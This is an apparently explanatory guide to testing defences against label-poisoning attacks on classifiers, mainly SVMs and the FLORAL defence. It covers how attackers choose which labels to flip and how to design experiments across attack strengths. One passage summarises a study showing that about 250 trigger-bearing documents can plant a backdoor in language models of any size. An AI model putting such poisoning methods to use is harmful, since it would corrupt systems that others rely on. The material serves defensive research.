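# How to test a defence against label poisoning across attack strengths, and why the best defence can change

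## Label poisoning and the defences against it

In a label poisoning attack, someone changes some of the labels in a training set, but not the inputs, so that the trained model makes more errors. The attack targets supervised classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples to classify new cases. A defence changes the training procedure to limit the damage. The defence that works best when many labels are poisoned may do worse than other defences, or even than no defence, when the attacker has changed only a few.

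Suppose a developer has 1,000 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". Before the developer trains a classifier on them, an attacker reverses the labels on 50 reviews and leaves the text unchanged. The poisoned fraction, the share of training labels the attacker has changed, is 5%. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes FLORAL, a defence against this kind of tampering. In an example from the paper's conference slides, a review whose writer cannot understand the film's high ratings is labelled "positive".

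Attackers can do this without breaking into a database. A spam filter that learns from its users' reports takes labels from anyone with an account. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) mention this route in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, and also PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asks users to check its classifications. False labels are hard to spot afterwards. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that label flips, unlike some other attacks, put no strange-looking artefacts into the data. Someone who reread the 50 reviews would still notice the false labels, but few developers reread a whole training set. Rereading would not help with some data, such as the high-dimensional records of communication systems, which a human expert cannot easily interpret (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, *Defending Distributed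 Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2020).

### Random noise, chosen flips and the attacker's aim

Most training sets contain some honest mistakes. Random label noise is the usual model for them: each label has some chance of being wrong, whatever harm the error does. An adversarial flip is a label that an attacker picks because changing it hurts. Xiao and colleagues write the attacker's problem as follows, with y for the true labels, z for the labels after the attack and f_z for the classifier that results from training on z:

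choose z to maximise the error of f_z, subject to zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most L training points.

The attacker's problem is hard because the classifier f_z changes with each candidate set of flips. The attacker therefore has to predict the result of training, and practical attacks find only approximate solutions. Much of this research assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm. Most real attackers know less, so a defence tested under this assumption faces something close to a worst case.

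Attackers also have different goals. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to lower overall accuracy. Other attackers want errors in only one class. For example, someone attacking a system that recognises authorised users may want it to accept intruders, without trying to make it reject authorised users. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause errors on one input or a few, such as the reviews of one film. Overall accuracy is a good measure of an indiscriminate attack but a poor measure of a targeted one, which can succeed completely while barely changing the average. FLORAL and the defences that Bal and colleagues compare it with mainly address indiscriminate attacks.

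### The support vector machine

Much of the early research attacked one type of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), and FLORAL builds on it too. An SVM draws a boundary between two classes, which the formulas write as +1 and −1. Where several boundaries would separate the training points, it takes the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the boundary and the nearest points on either side. Real data rarely leave such a strip empty, so training permits violations and charges for them. It minimises

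½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where f(x) is a score whose sign gives the class. A small ‖w‖ corresponds to a wide margin. The sum adds a penalty for each point that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the setting C is the price of those violations. With a high C the boundary follows the training labels closely, false ones included. With a low C it can pass some of them by.

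Training gives each point a weight λᵢ between 0 and C, and the score of a new input x is

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Points well clear of the margin on their own side get a weight of 0, so deleting them would not move the boundary. Only the points with a positive weight, called support vectors, determine it. A point that violates the margin gets the maximum weight, C. A flipped label can therefore do a lot of harm, because flipping the label of a positive review far from the boundary on its own side turns a point with no influence into a large violation with as much influence as the SVM allows.

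The kernel, k, is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Bal and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where gamma (γ) controls how fast similarity falls with distance. At a gamma of 1, two points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37, and two points two units apart have a similarity of 0.02. At a gamma of 0.5, these similarities rise to 0.61 and 0.14. A high gamma therefore makes each training point's influence local, so the boundary can bend around a single false label, while a low gamma spreads the influence, so neighbours with correct labels can outweigh the false one.

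### Early attacks

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a first defence. In the same researchers' *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), the attacker designs and adds new training points. In experiments on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Bal and colleagues credit the 2012 paper with the first analysis of label poisoning, but the 2011 paper fits that description better because the later attack alters the input as well as the label.

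Also in 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem with a budget. They trained SVMs on 100 artificial points, flipped 20 labels either at random or by their method, and measured the error on 800 test points.

| Data and classifier | No flips | 20 random flips | 20 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
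| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 40.8% |

Both flip columns have a poisoned fraction of 20%, but the chosen flips did several times more damage than the random ones. Random flips were close to harmless on the linear pattern and raised error by four or five percentage points on the parabolic one, while chosen flips did severe damage in every case. Xiao and colleagues tested chosen flips on ten real data sets, with 200 training points each and results averaged over 60 repetitions. They found that 20 flips often drove an SVM with an RBF kernel to 50% error, which is no better than chance. The poisoned fraction is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength unless one also knows how the attacker picked the labels.

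### How each defence treats a suspect label

The bluntest defence is to delete suspect points. In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) first cluster the training points by their inputs alone, which groups similar reviews together. They then add the label, multiplied by a chosen factor, as another coordinate and compute how far each point is from others in its cluster. A review labelled negative among dozens of similar reviews labelled positive is then far from the others, and Curie removes every point whose distance exceeds a threshold. Laishram and Phoha designed Curie for attackers who inject new points, which can be deleted without losing anything of value. Under label poisoning, a poisoned point is a genuine input with a wrong label, so deleting it also discards the information in the input.

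Relabelling keeps each training input but may change its label. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) give each point the most common label among its k nearest training points, provided a large enough share of them have that label. The rule works best on flips far from the boundary, where points of the true class surround the flipped one. Where the two classes overlap, it also overwrites correct labels. Paudice and colleagues tested it on three data sets with 100 training points each. Without a defence, poisoning 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5. With relabelling, the error stayed near its unpoisoned level on two of the sets and rose very slightly on the third. With no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. Bal and colleagues call this method LS-SVM, for label sanitisation, but Weerasinghe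 and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the least-squares SVM, a different method.

Weerasinghe and colleagues keep suspect points and their labels but reduce the points' influence. Their defence, K-LID, uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how quickly neighbours accumulate moving outward from a point. Using distances from the kernel, they compute it once against points with the same label and once against points with the opposite label, then take the ratio. Flipped points tend to have unusual ratios. They then multiply C for each point by a factor between 0.1 and 1, so the most suspect points can have only about a tenth of the normal maximum weight. The defender must know roughly what ratios flipped and genuine points produce, and can learn this by simulating an attack, from experience with similar data or from an expert who checks a sample. Weerasinghe and colleagues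 report that K-LID lowered error rates by 10% on average, but in those experiments they used the ratios of the attacked and untouched points, which a real defender would have to estimate.

LN-SVM, the label-noise robust SVM that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in 2011, corrects the matrix of kernel values used in training instead of looking for suspect points. It assumes that every label has the same probability μ of being wrong, independently of the others. Under that assumption, the expected product of two points' labels is multiplied by (1 − 2μ)², or 0.64 when μ is 10%, while the product of each point's label with itself stays at 1. Training on the corrected matrix spreads weight over more points, so fewer of them dominate the boundary. The assumption fits random noise but not an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Xiao and colleagues found that LN-SVM resisted random flips but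 still suffered greatly from the flips their attacks chose.

FLORAL is a form of adversarial training, or training on simulated attacks. In each round it flips the labels of some high-weight points and adjusts the SVM to the result, so that the final boundary depends less on any particular label. It does not explicitly judge which labels are false. Some of the simulated flips reverse labels that the real attacker has already flipped, which restores the correct label when there are only two classes. Bal and colleagues estimate that FLORAL corrects 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels in this way. Other simulated flips change correct labels, which adds new errors to the training data.

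Another approach keeps every label but limits how much each one can affect the result. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes combining the predictions of several classifiers to weaken the effect of poisoned data. In one version, the defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A false label can then corrupt only the model trained on its part, but every model learns from less data. Computation is another drawback. Laishram and Phoha object that an earlier ensemble defence needed between 3 and 50 classifiers, and add that its designers had not tried it against the more intelligent attacks.

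### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on unpoisoned labels. Robust accuracy is accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on poisoned labels. In research on manipulated inputs, "robust accuracy" usually means accuracy on test examples that an attacker has altered instead.

Both figures should be compared with the undefended baseline, which is the same model trained on the same data without the defence. For example, if a defended classifier reaches 85% accuracy when a fifth of the labels are false, that is a good result if the baseline has fallen to 60%, but a bad one if the baseline is still at 86%.

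Comparing defences at only one attack strength can also mislead. Paudice and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, k, in their relabelling rule on a breast cancer data set. A large k gave lower error when the poisoned fraction was high, but a small k was slightly better when it was low or zero. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an earlier SVM built to withstand manipulated inputs. It gives unsatisfactory results when the real attack is more or less severe than the one it was designed for.

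Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, had already proposed repeating the evaluation at increasing attack strengths and plotting the results. In their spam-filtering example, the attacker changed words in incoming emails but not the training labels. Eight candidate filters performed very similarly with no attack, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. As the attacker changed more words per email, the filters' scores fell at different rates, reaching zero at between 30 and 50 words.

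The same plot works for label poisoning, with the poisoned fraction on the horizontal axis and one curve for each method, including the undefended baseline. The curves can cross, so it is useful to identify both the attack strengths at which a defence is better than no defence and those at which it is better than the other defences. These ranges can differ. For example, a defence might beat the undefended baseline at every poisoned fraction above 5% but be the best choice only above 25%.

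## Choose what to vary: the poisoned fraction, the attacker's budget and the assumed budget

When papers plot accuracy against attack strength, they usually call the attack strength the budget, but they use that word for three different quantities. The attacker's budget is the largest number of labels that the real attacker can change. The poisoned fraction is the share of training labels that the attacker has changed. The assumed budget is a setting of the defence that specifies the attack strength to expect or simulate.

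For example, an attacker whose accounts supply 100 of the 500 labels in a training set has a budget of 100. If the attacker changes 50 of them, the poisoned fraction is 10%. The defender knows neither figure and might set the defence's assumed budget to 25 false labels.

### How the word "budget" causes confusion

In the FLORAL paper, "attacker's budget" sometimes means the poisoned fraction and sometimes a setting of the defence. When Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL stays more accurate than other methods as the attacker's budget grows, they mean the fraction of training labels that are poisoned. This ranges from 5% to 25% in Moon, a synthetic set of two-dimensional points, and from 10% to 40% in IMDB, a set of film reviews. When they test FLORAL's sensitivity to the attacker's budget, they instead vary B, a setting that controls the attack FLORAL simulates during training. They also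 vary B on clean data, where there is no real attacker.

Confusing the attacker's budget with the assumed budget can change what a result appears to mean. Suppose an experimenter keeps the poisoned fraction at 10%, raises the number of simulated flips from 5 to 125 and finds that accuracy falls. The attack never changed, so the result shows only that a high assumed budget works badly against this attack. But if the horizontal axis is labelled "attacker budget", the graph would seem to show the defence failing against stronger attackers. An ordinary SVM has no assumed budget, so its accuracy would be a flat line on the same graph, as if no attack could hurt it.

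The attacker can also have more than one budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on data from several contributors, one of whom is malicious. They call the share of the data that the attacker controls "write-access", and the share of those points whose labels the attacker may flip the "local budget". Multiplying the two gives the "global budget", the share of all labels that the attacker can corrupt. An attacker with write-access to 40% of the data and a local budget of 25% has a global budget of 10%, the same as an attacker with write-access to 10% and a local budget of 100%.

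El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wide write-access helps an attacker more than a large local budget, because controlling more points gives the attacker more ways to steer training. A paper that describes "a 40% attacker" should therefore specify whether 40% is the share of labels the attacker could change or the share it did change.

An attack's strength also depends on when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. In the same experiments, the attacker knows the model's current parameters and chooses new flips in every epoch, or pass through the training data. A global budget of 0.1% was enough to lower accuracy by around 6%. An attacker who has to choose all the flips before training starts is weaker with the same budget, so the two attacks should not be plotted on the same axis.

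A budget is also only an upper limit. Some of the labels that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack selects already have the value the attacker wants, so a single pass can leave part of the budget unused. The safest way to measure the poisoned fraction is to compare the labels before and after the attack and count those that differ.

### How FLORAL trains

FLORAL works with the dual form of the SVM training problem, in which the unknowns are the weights λ of the training points. Kᵢⱼ stands here for the kernel's similarity between points i and j, because FLORAL uses the letter k for a number of flips. The problem is to

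minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Kᵢⱼ − Σᵢ λᵢ

subject to Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ C.

The last sum favours large weights. The double sum penalises weight more on a point among similar points with the same label than on a point among similar points with the opposite label. Weight therefore collects near the boundary and on points whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. The constraints make the total weight of the positive points equal to that of the negative points, and cap each weight at C.

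FLORAL starts with every weight at zero. There is nothing to rank at that stage, so Bal and colleagues allow one warm-up round. Each later round goes as follows:

1. Rank the training points by weight and take the B highest as candidates.
2. Choose k of the candidates at random and flip their labels. The result is a temporary set of labels, ỹ.
3. Using ỹ, compute the gradient of the dual objective, gᵢ = Σⱼ ỹᵢ ỹⱼ Kᵢⱼ λⱼ − 1, which measures how fast the objective rises as each weight increases. Take a small step the other way, to zᵢ = λᵢ − η gᵢ, where η is the learning rate.
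4. This step may break the constraints, so replace z with the nearest set of weights that satisfies them. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent".
5. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

The projection sets each new weight to zᵢ − μỹᵢ, clipped to between 0 and C, where μ is a single number chosen so that the two classes' weights have equal totals. For IMDB, where an exact solution would be slow, FLORAL approximates μ by repeated updates.

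FLORAL runs for 500 rounds on Moon and 1,000 on IMDB. Each set of flips influences only one small training step, because FLORAL does not train a complete SVM between sets. Each round also starts again from the labels that the defender received, so flips do not accumulate. Bal and colleagues define a simulated label as y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2uᵢ), where yᵢ is the received label and uᵢ is 1 if the point is flipped and 0 otherwise.

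In FLORAL, k is the number of labels that change in each round, and B, which Bal and colleagues call the attacker budget, determines how widely those changes are spread. Both are settings of the defence. The real attack, which poisons 5% to 25% of the labels in the Moon dataset, ends before FLORAL's first round.

### One round on the Moon data

The Moon training sets have 500 points. With B = 50 and k = 25, FLORAL takes the 50 points with the highest weights and flips the labels of 25 of them, which is 5% of all labels. Each of those 50 points has a 50% chance of having its label flipped, and the other 450 have no chance.

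Flipping a poisoned label restores it and flipping a clean one adds an error, so the outcome depends on how many of the candidates are poisoned. The table gives the average outcome of one round in three cases.

| Poisoned labels in the training set | Poisoned labels among the 50 candidates | Restored | Newly false | False labels during the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
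| 50 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |

On average, a round reduces the number of false labels only if more than half of the candidates are poisoned. Ranking by weight makes this more likely than choosing at random, because false labels far from the boundary tend to get high weights. With no attack, every simulated flip is an error.

If a point remains a candidate over many rounds, its label is flipped in a fraction k/B of them. Its average label is therefore (1 − 2k/B) times the label the defender received. With k = 25 and B = 50, the label is positive in half the rounds and negative in the other half, so it averages zero and has almost no consistent effect on training. With k = 25 and B = 250, the average is 0.8 times the received label, so the label keeps most of its effect. The same applies to true and false labels, so FLORAL also discards correct information about influential points.

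Bal and colleagues measured FLORAL's recovery rate on Moon at poisoned fractions of 5%, 10% and 25%, and found that it corrects 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels. This rate is hard to judge without knowing k. Flipping 125 of the 500 labels at random would restore 25% of the poisoned ones on average. With k = 25, random flips would restore only 5%, so a rate of 25% to 35% would show that the ranking finds poisoned labels well. But when 25% of the labels are poisoned, 125 are false, and one round with k = 25 can restore at most 20% of them. At that fraction, at least, the reported rate must therefore come from a larger k or from a count over several rounds.

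The recovery rate also leaves out the correct labels that FLORAL flips, so it cannot show whether the labels used in training were more accurate overall than those the defender received.

### Why the game is not zero-sum

Bal and colleagues describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the model, whose weights are set first, and the follower is a simulated attacker, which then flips labels.

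In adversarial training against manipulated inputs, the attacker usually maximises the same loss that the model minimises, which makes the contest zero-sum. With labels, the attacker would have to find the k flips that most increase the SVM's penalty for margin violations. Bal and colleagues object that this penalty is only an upper bound on the classification error, so raising it need not raise the error. The search would also be enormous, since there are about 10⁴² ways to choose 25 labels from 500.

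They also argue that flipping points far from the boundary, where false labels are easy to spot, produces the largest penalties, so the defence would neglect the points that determine the boundary. This is hard to reconcile with their own Moon experiments, in which the real attack flips such distant points.

In FLORAL, the simulated attacker maximises the total weight of the flipped points, Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ, while the model minimises the dual objective. These are different quantities, so a gain for one side is not an equal loss for the other. The attacker's problem is easy to solve because it only requires sorting the weights.

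### What the stability theorem promises

The theorem concerns an equilibrium, a set of weights λ̂ that does not change when the simulated attacker responds to it and the model takes another step. If the weights start close enough to λ̂ and the learning rate is small enough, they stay close and converge to λ̂. The proof assumes no tie over which k points have the highest weights, so a small change in the weights does not change the attacker's choice of labels. With the labels fixed, each step brings the weights closer to λ̂.

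The theorem shows that training converges, but the resulting classifier may or may not be accurate. The weights λ̂ solve the SVM problem for one particular set of labels, which includes the real attacker's remaining false labels and any new errors from the simulated attack.

The theorem's conditions also differ from those of the experiments:

- Training starts with all weights at zero, which may be far from λ̂.
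- The attacker in the proof always flips the top k points, but FLORAL chooses k at random from B, so the labels keep changing even when the weights are close to λ̂.
- Every point that violates the margin at λ̂ has the same weight, C. If more than k points do so, there is a tie for the top k.

Bal and colleagues add a result that guarantees convergence from any starting point, provided that

2(κ_y + κ′_y)k / (1 − κ_λ) < half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest weights in λ̂.

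The constants κ_y and κ′_y measure how strongly an update reacts to changed labels, and κ_λ measures how strongly it reacts to changed weights. The Moon experiments cannot meet this condition. With C = 10, half the gap is at most 5. By the paper's definitions, κ_y is at least C divided by the number of training points, or 0.02, and 1 − κ_λ is at most the learning rate, which was no higher than 0.0007. For k = 25, the left side of the condition is therefore more than 1,400. FLORAL may still converge in practice, but only the experiments can provide evidence of that.

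### Which values of B and k the experiments used

FLORAL is described with k far smaller than B, but in the experiments B is only twice k. At B = 2k, the label of a point that remains a candidate averages to zero, while at B = 10k it keeps 80% of its value on average. The published experiments therefore tested a version of FLORAL that cancels the labels of influential points much more completely than the description suggests.

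Bal and colleagues are also inconsistent about the values of B. Their settings for Moon list k as 5, 10, 25, 50 or 125 and B as 10, 20, 50, 100 or 250, but their description of the sensitivity experiment gives B the values listed for k. If B is twice k, a B of 5, 25 or 125 would require half a flip, so they probably varied k and mislabelled it as B. The paper doesn't confirm this, so "B = 50" could mean either 25 or 50 flips per round. Anyone reproducing the experiment would need to check the published code to see which setting was varied.

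The percentages for IMDB have a similar problem. The paper describes k as a percentage of the training set, which is correct for Moon, where 5 to 125 labels are 1% to 25% of 500. For IMDB, the paper lists values of 250, 1,250, 2,500 and 6,250. These are 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the original 25,000 training reviews, but Bal and colleagues trained on only 20,000 of them, so the actual shares are 1.25%, 6.25%, 12.5% and 31.25%. A paper can prevent this confusion by giving both the number of flipped labels and the size of the training set that the model used.

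### Vary the attack and the defence separately

The poisoned fraction and the assumed budget can each change the result, so an experiment should vary both and test every combination. The table shows such a design for FLORAL on Moon, with B fixed at 2k. Each cell is one condition and gives the highest share of labels that could be false during a round, which occurs if every simulated flip changes a correct label.

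| Real poisoned fraction | No defence | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| 15% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 21% | 22% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 25% | 25% | 26% | 27% | 30% | 35% | 50% |

The experimenter trains a model in each condition and measures its accuracy on correctly labelled test data. The top row has no attack, so comparing its defended models with its undefended model shows how much accuracy each defence setting loses when there is no poisoning. The "no defence" column gives the baseline accuracy at each poisoned fraction.

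A defender has to choose k without knowing the poisoned fraction, so the whole column for a given k shows what could happen after choosing it. A single row shows which k would have been best if the defender had known the attack. If the best k is the same in every row, the choice is easy. But in Bal and colleagues' sensitivity experiment, low values of k did better on clean data and higher values did better as poisoning increased.

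The design has 36 conditions, so with five train/test splits, the number Bal and colleagues used, it needs 180 training runs for one defence. If that is too many, an experimenter can drop some middle values but should keep the top row and the "no defence" column. The ratio of B to k should be tested separately in a smaller experiment, for example with k fixed at 25 and B at 50, 125 and 250, at poisoned fractions of 0%, 10% and 25%.

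Other defences need their own version of the second axis. LN-SVM's μ, the assumed probability that a label is wrong, is a direct estimate of the poisoned fraction. FLORAL's k is not such an estimate, because the simulated flips are added to the real ones, so there is no reason to expect 5% simulated flips to work best against 5% poisoning. A defender can also set the confidence thresholds in Curie and the relabelling method for more or less poisoning.

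Bal and colleagues set these three defences to match the true poisoning level of each data set, for example with μ at 0.05 for 5% poisoning. For FLORAL, they reported the best-performing k at each level. Their main comparison therefore shows how the methods perform with settings chosen to suit the attack, but not how they perform when a defender prepares for 5% poisoning and the attacker poisons 25%, or the reverse.

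### Fraction or absolute count

The horizontal axis can show the poisoned fraction or the number of poisoned labels. The choice matters when an experimenter compares training sets of different sizes or applies a result from a small set to a large one. On a single data set it makes no difference, since 5% of 500 labels is always 25.

Many real attackers can change only a limited number of labels. Someone with 50 accounts who can submit two false spam reports from each can change 100 labels. The poisoned fraction is then 10% in a training set of 1,000 labels and 0.1% in a set of 100,000. Collecting more data from honest users is therefore a defence if the damage depends on the poisoned fraction, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned labels.

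Evidence for the count comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after that phrase but behave normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger is called a backdoor.

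The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the fraction fell more than 20-fold with little change in the attack's success. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They conclude that researchers should analyse poisoning by the number of poisoned examples, not the percentage.

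That conclusion concerns backdoors in language models, and label flips may behave differently. A backdoor attacker writes whole documents around a rare trigger, so the clean data contain almost nothing that contradicts what the model learns about the trigger. When an attacker flips labels to lower overall accuracy, a false label on an ordinary film review has to outweigh the correct labels on similar reviews, and the number of those correct labels grows with the training set.

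The case for varying the poisoned fraction is stronger for overall damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the training text was poisoned, then compared how well the two models in each pair predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to εᵃ, a power of the poisoned fraction. They note that they used larger fractions than backdoor research does because they wanted to measure overall damage. This experiment did not involve label flips either, but its outcome measure is closer to the loss of accuracy that an indiscriminate label attack causes.

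Even so, equal fractions did not always cause equal damage. The exponent a changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues also analyse a simplified regression problem in which the poison shifts the labels. There, the exponent depends on the amount of data relative to the number of dimensions. When q, the parameter that controls how common extreme data points are, is 4, the exponent is about 0.67 if data and dimensions grow in proportion, and 1.5 if data are plentiful. Doubling the poisoned fraction would multiply the damage by 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

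The poisoned fraction is therefore a reasonable default axis for indiscriminate label poisoning, as long as the experimenter also reports the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples may be the better axis.

An experimenter can also test whether the poisoned fraction or the number of false labels is the better measure of attack strength. Moon is synthetic, so the experimenter can easily generate training sets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 points. One series would keep the poisoned fraction at 5%, which means 25, 50, 100 and 200 false labels. Another would keep the count at 25, so that the fraction falls from 5% to about 0.6%. More data can improve accuracy even without an attack, so both series should be judged by the accuracy lost relative to a clean training set of the same size. If the loss stays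 constant in the first series and shrinks in the second, the fraction is the better measure. If the loss grows in the first and stays constant in the second, the count is better.

The assumed budget needs the same care when the training set grows. If k stays at 25, FLORAL flips 5% of the labels per round in a set of 500 but only about 0.6% in a set of 4,000. To keep the simulated attack at 5%, the experimenter would have to raise k to 200, and B to 400 if B stays at twice k.

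## Make the poisoned training sets

A poisoned fraction of 10% determines how many labels to flip but not which ones, so the experimenter has to choose them as an attacker would.

### Ways to choose which labels to flip

The simplest method is to flip labels chosen at random. This is quick and gives a useful baseline, but papers differ in what they mean by "random". When Xiao and colleagues compared attacks on artificial data, their random attack was the most damaging of ten random draws, so it was stronger than a typical draw.

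Other methods use a model trained on correct labels to choose which labels to flip. For Moon, Bal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the clean data and flipped the labels of the points farthest from its boundary. For IMDB, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on the correctly labelled reviews. They then ranked the reviews by how sharply the model's loss changes when the input changes slightly (the gradient of the loss with respect to the input) and flipped the labels of the highest-ranked reviews. Both methods rank the points once, without checking whether the flips raise the error of a new model trained on the poisoned data.

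Three published attacks take retraining into account. Xiao and colleagues' alfa searches for a set of labels that a new SVM can fit well but the original SVM fits badly. Training on these labels moves the boundary away from its original position, while the low training loss gives little sign of the attack. Their alfa-tilt instead maximises the angle between the boundaries before and after the attack, as a stand-in for the test error. The attacker generates many candidate sets of label flips, partly at random, and keeps the one that tilts the boundary most.

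LFA, by Paudice and colleagues, flips one label at a time, each time choosing the flip that most increases the loss on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. Finding that flip requires training a model for every candidate at every step. Flipping 125 of Moon's 500 labels would take 54,750 training runs, and flipping 40% of the 20,000 IMDB labels would take about 128 million. Experimenters therefore tend to need a faster method for large data sets, such as a single ranking.

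Retraining can be worth the extra computation. Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on five real data sets with 500 training points each. At a poisoned fraction of 20%, their optimised attacks brought the SVM's error close to 50%, while the error hardly reached 30% when they flipped random points, the nearest points or the farthest points. Flipping the farthest points worked fairly well against linear SVMs but not against SVMs with an RBF kernel.

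### Equal fractions, unequal damage

Bal and colleagues trained an undefended SVM with an RBF kernel on Moon under four of these attacks. With no attack, its accuracy at the end of training was 0.968. The table gives its accuracy after each attack, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned fraction | Far from boundary | alfa-tilt | alfa | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
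| 10% | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| 25% | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.822 |

With 25% of the labels flipped, far-from-boundary flips lowered the SVM's accuracy by 25.1 percentage points and LFA flips lowered it by 14.6. Bal and colleagues also tested far-from-boundary flips at 15%, where accuracy was 0.823. So 75 of those flips lowered accuracy about as much as 125 LFA flips.

The ranking of the attacks by damage also changes with the poisoning level. At 5%, alfa-tilt did the most damage and the far-from-boundary flips caused a loss of only 1.1 points, but at 25% the far-from-boundary flips were the most damaging by a small margin. An experimenter who picks the strongest attack at one level may therefore be using a weaker one at other levels.

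Far-from-boundary flips did surprisingly well here, given how weak they were against RBF kernels in the earlier comparison. Moon has only two dimensions, so the points farthest from the boundary probably lie close together. When the attacker flips a whole region, few correctly labelled neighbours remain to outweigh the false labels.

The LFA column needs some caution. The FLORAL paper gives the SVM's C as 10 in its results table but as 1 in the caption of the matching graph. A lower C lets the SVM fit fewer of the false labels, so the setting may explain part of LFA's apparent weakness. Paudice and colleagues also designed LFA for linear classifiers and tested it on them, not on SVMs with an RBF kernel.

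Since the poisoned fraction does not determine the damage, papers should report a second measure of attack strength:

damage = undefended accuracy with no attack − undefended accuracy after the attack.

For example, on Moon with 25% of the labels poisoned, a defended accuracy of 85% would beat no defence by only 3 points under LFA but by 13 under far-from-boundary flips. Plotting the results against the poisoned fraction and, separately, against the damage shows such differences.

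The fraction of labels changed matters as well as the damage, because real attackers can change only a limited number of labels. A more damaging attack also isn't necessarily harder to stop. For example, a defence that looks for isolated false labels might undo a very damaging attack but miss a milder one.

### The same fraction against different models

The damage also depends on the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped random labels in two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They trained three undefended classifiers on 8,000 images from each set and tested them on 2,000 others. The classifiers were two linear models, logistic regression and a linear SVM, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. The table shows how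 many percentage points of accuracy each one lost.

| Data and classifier | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

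At 20%, the linear models lost 5 to 7 points and the random forest lost less than 1. A defence for the random forest would have almost nothing to repair, so testing it against this attack could show its drawbacks but very little of its benefit.

Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed, and each test image counts for 0.05 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the random forest lost less at 20% than at 5%, but the difference is only ten images and may well be chance. The gap between the forest and logistic regression on MNIST at 20% is 126 images, which is much less likely to be chance. The experiment used only random flips, so a random forest might be less resistant to flips chosen by an attacker.

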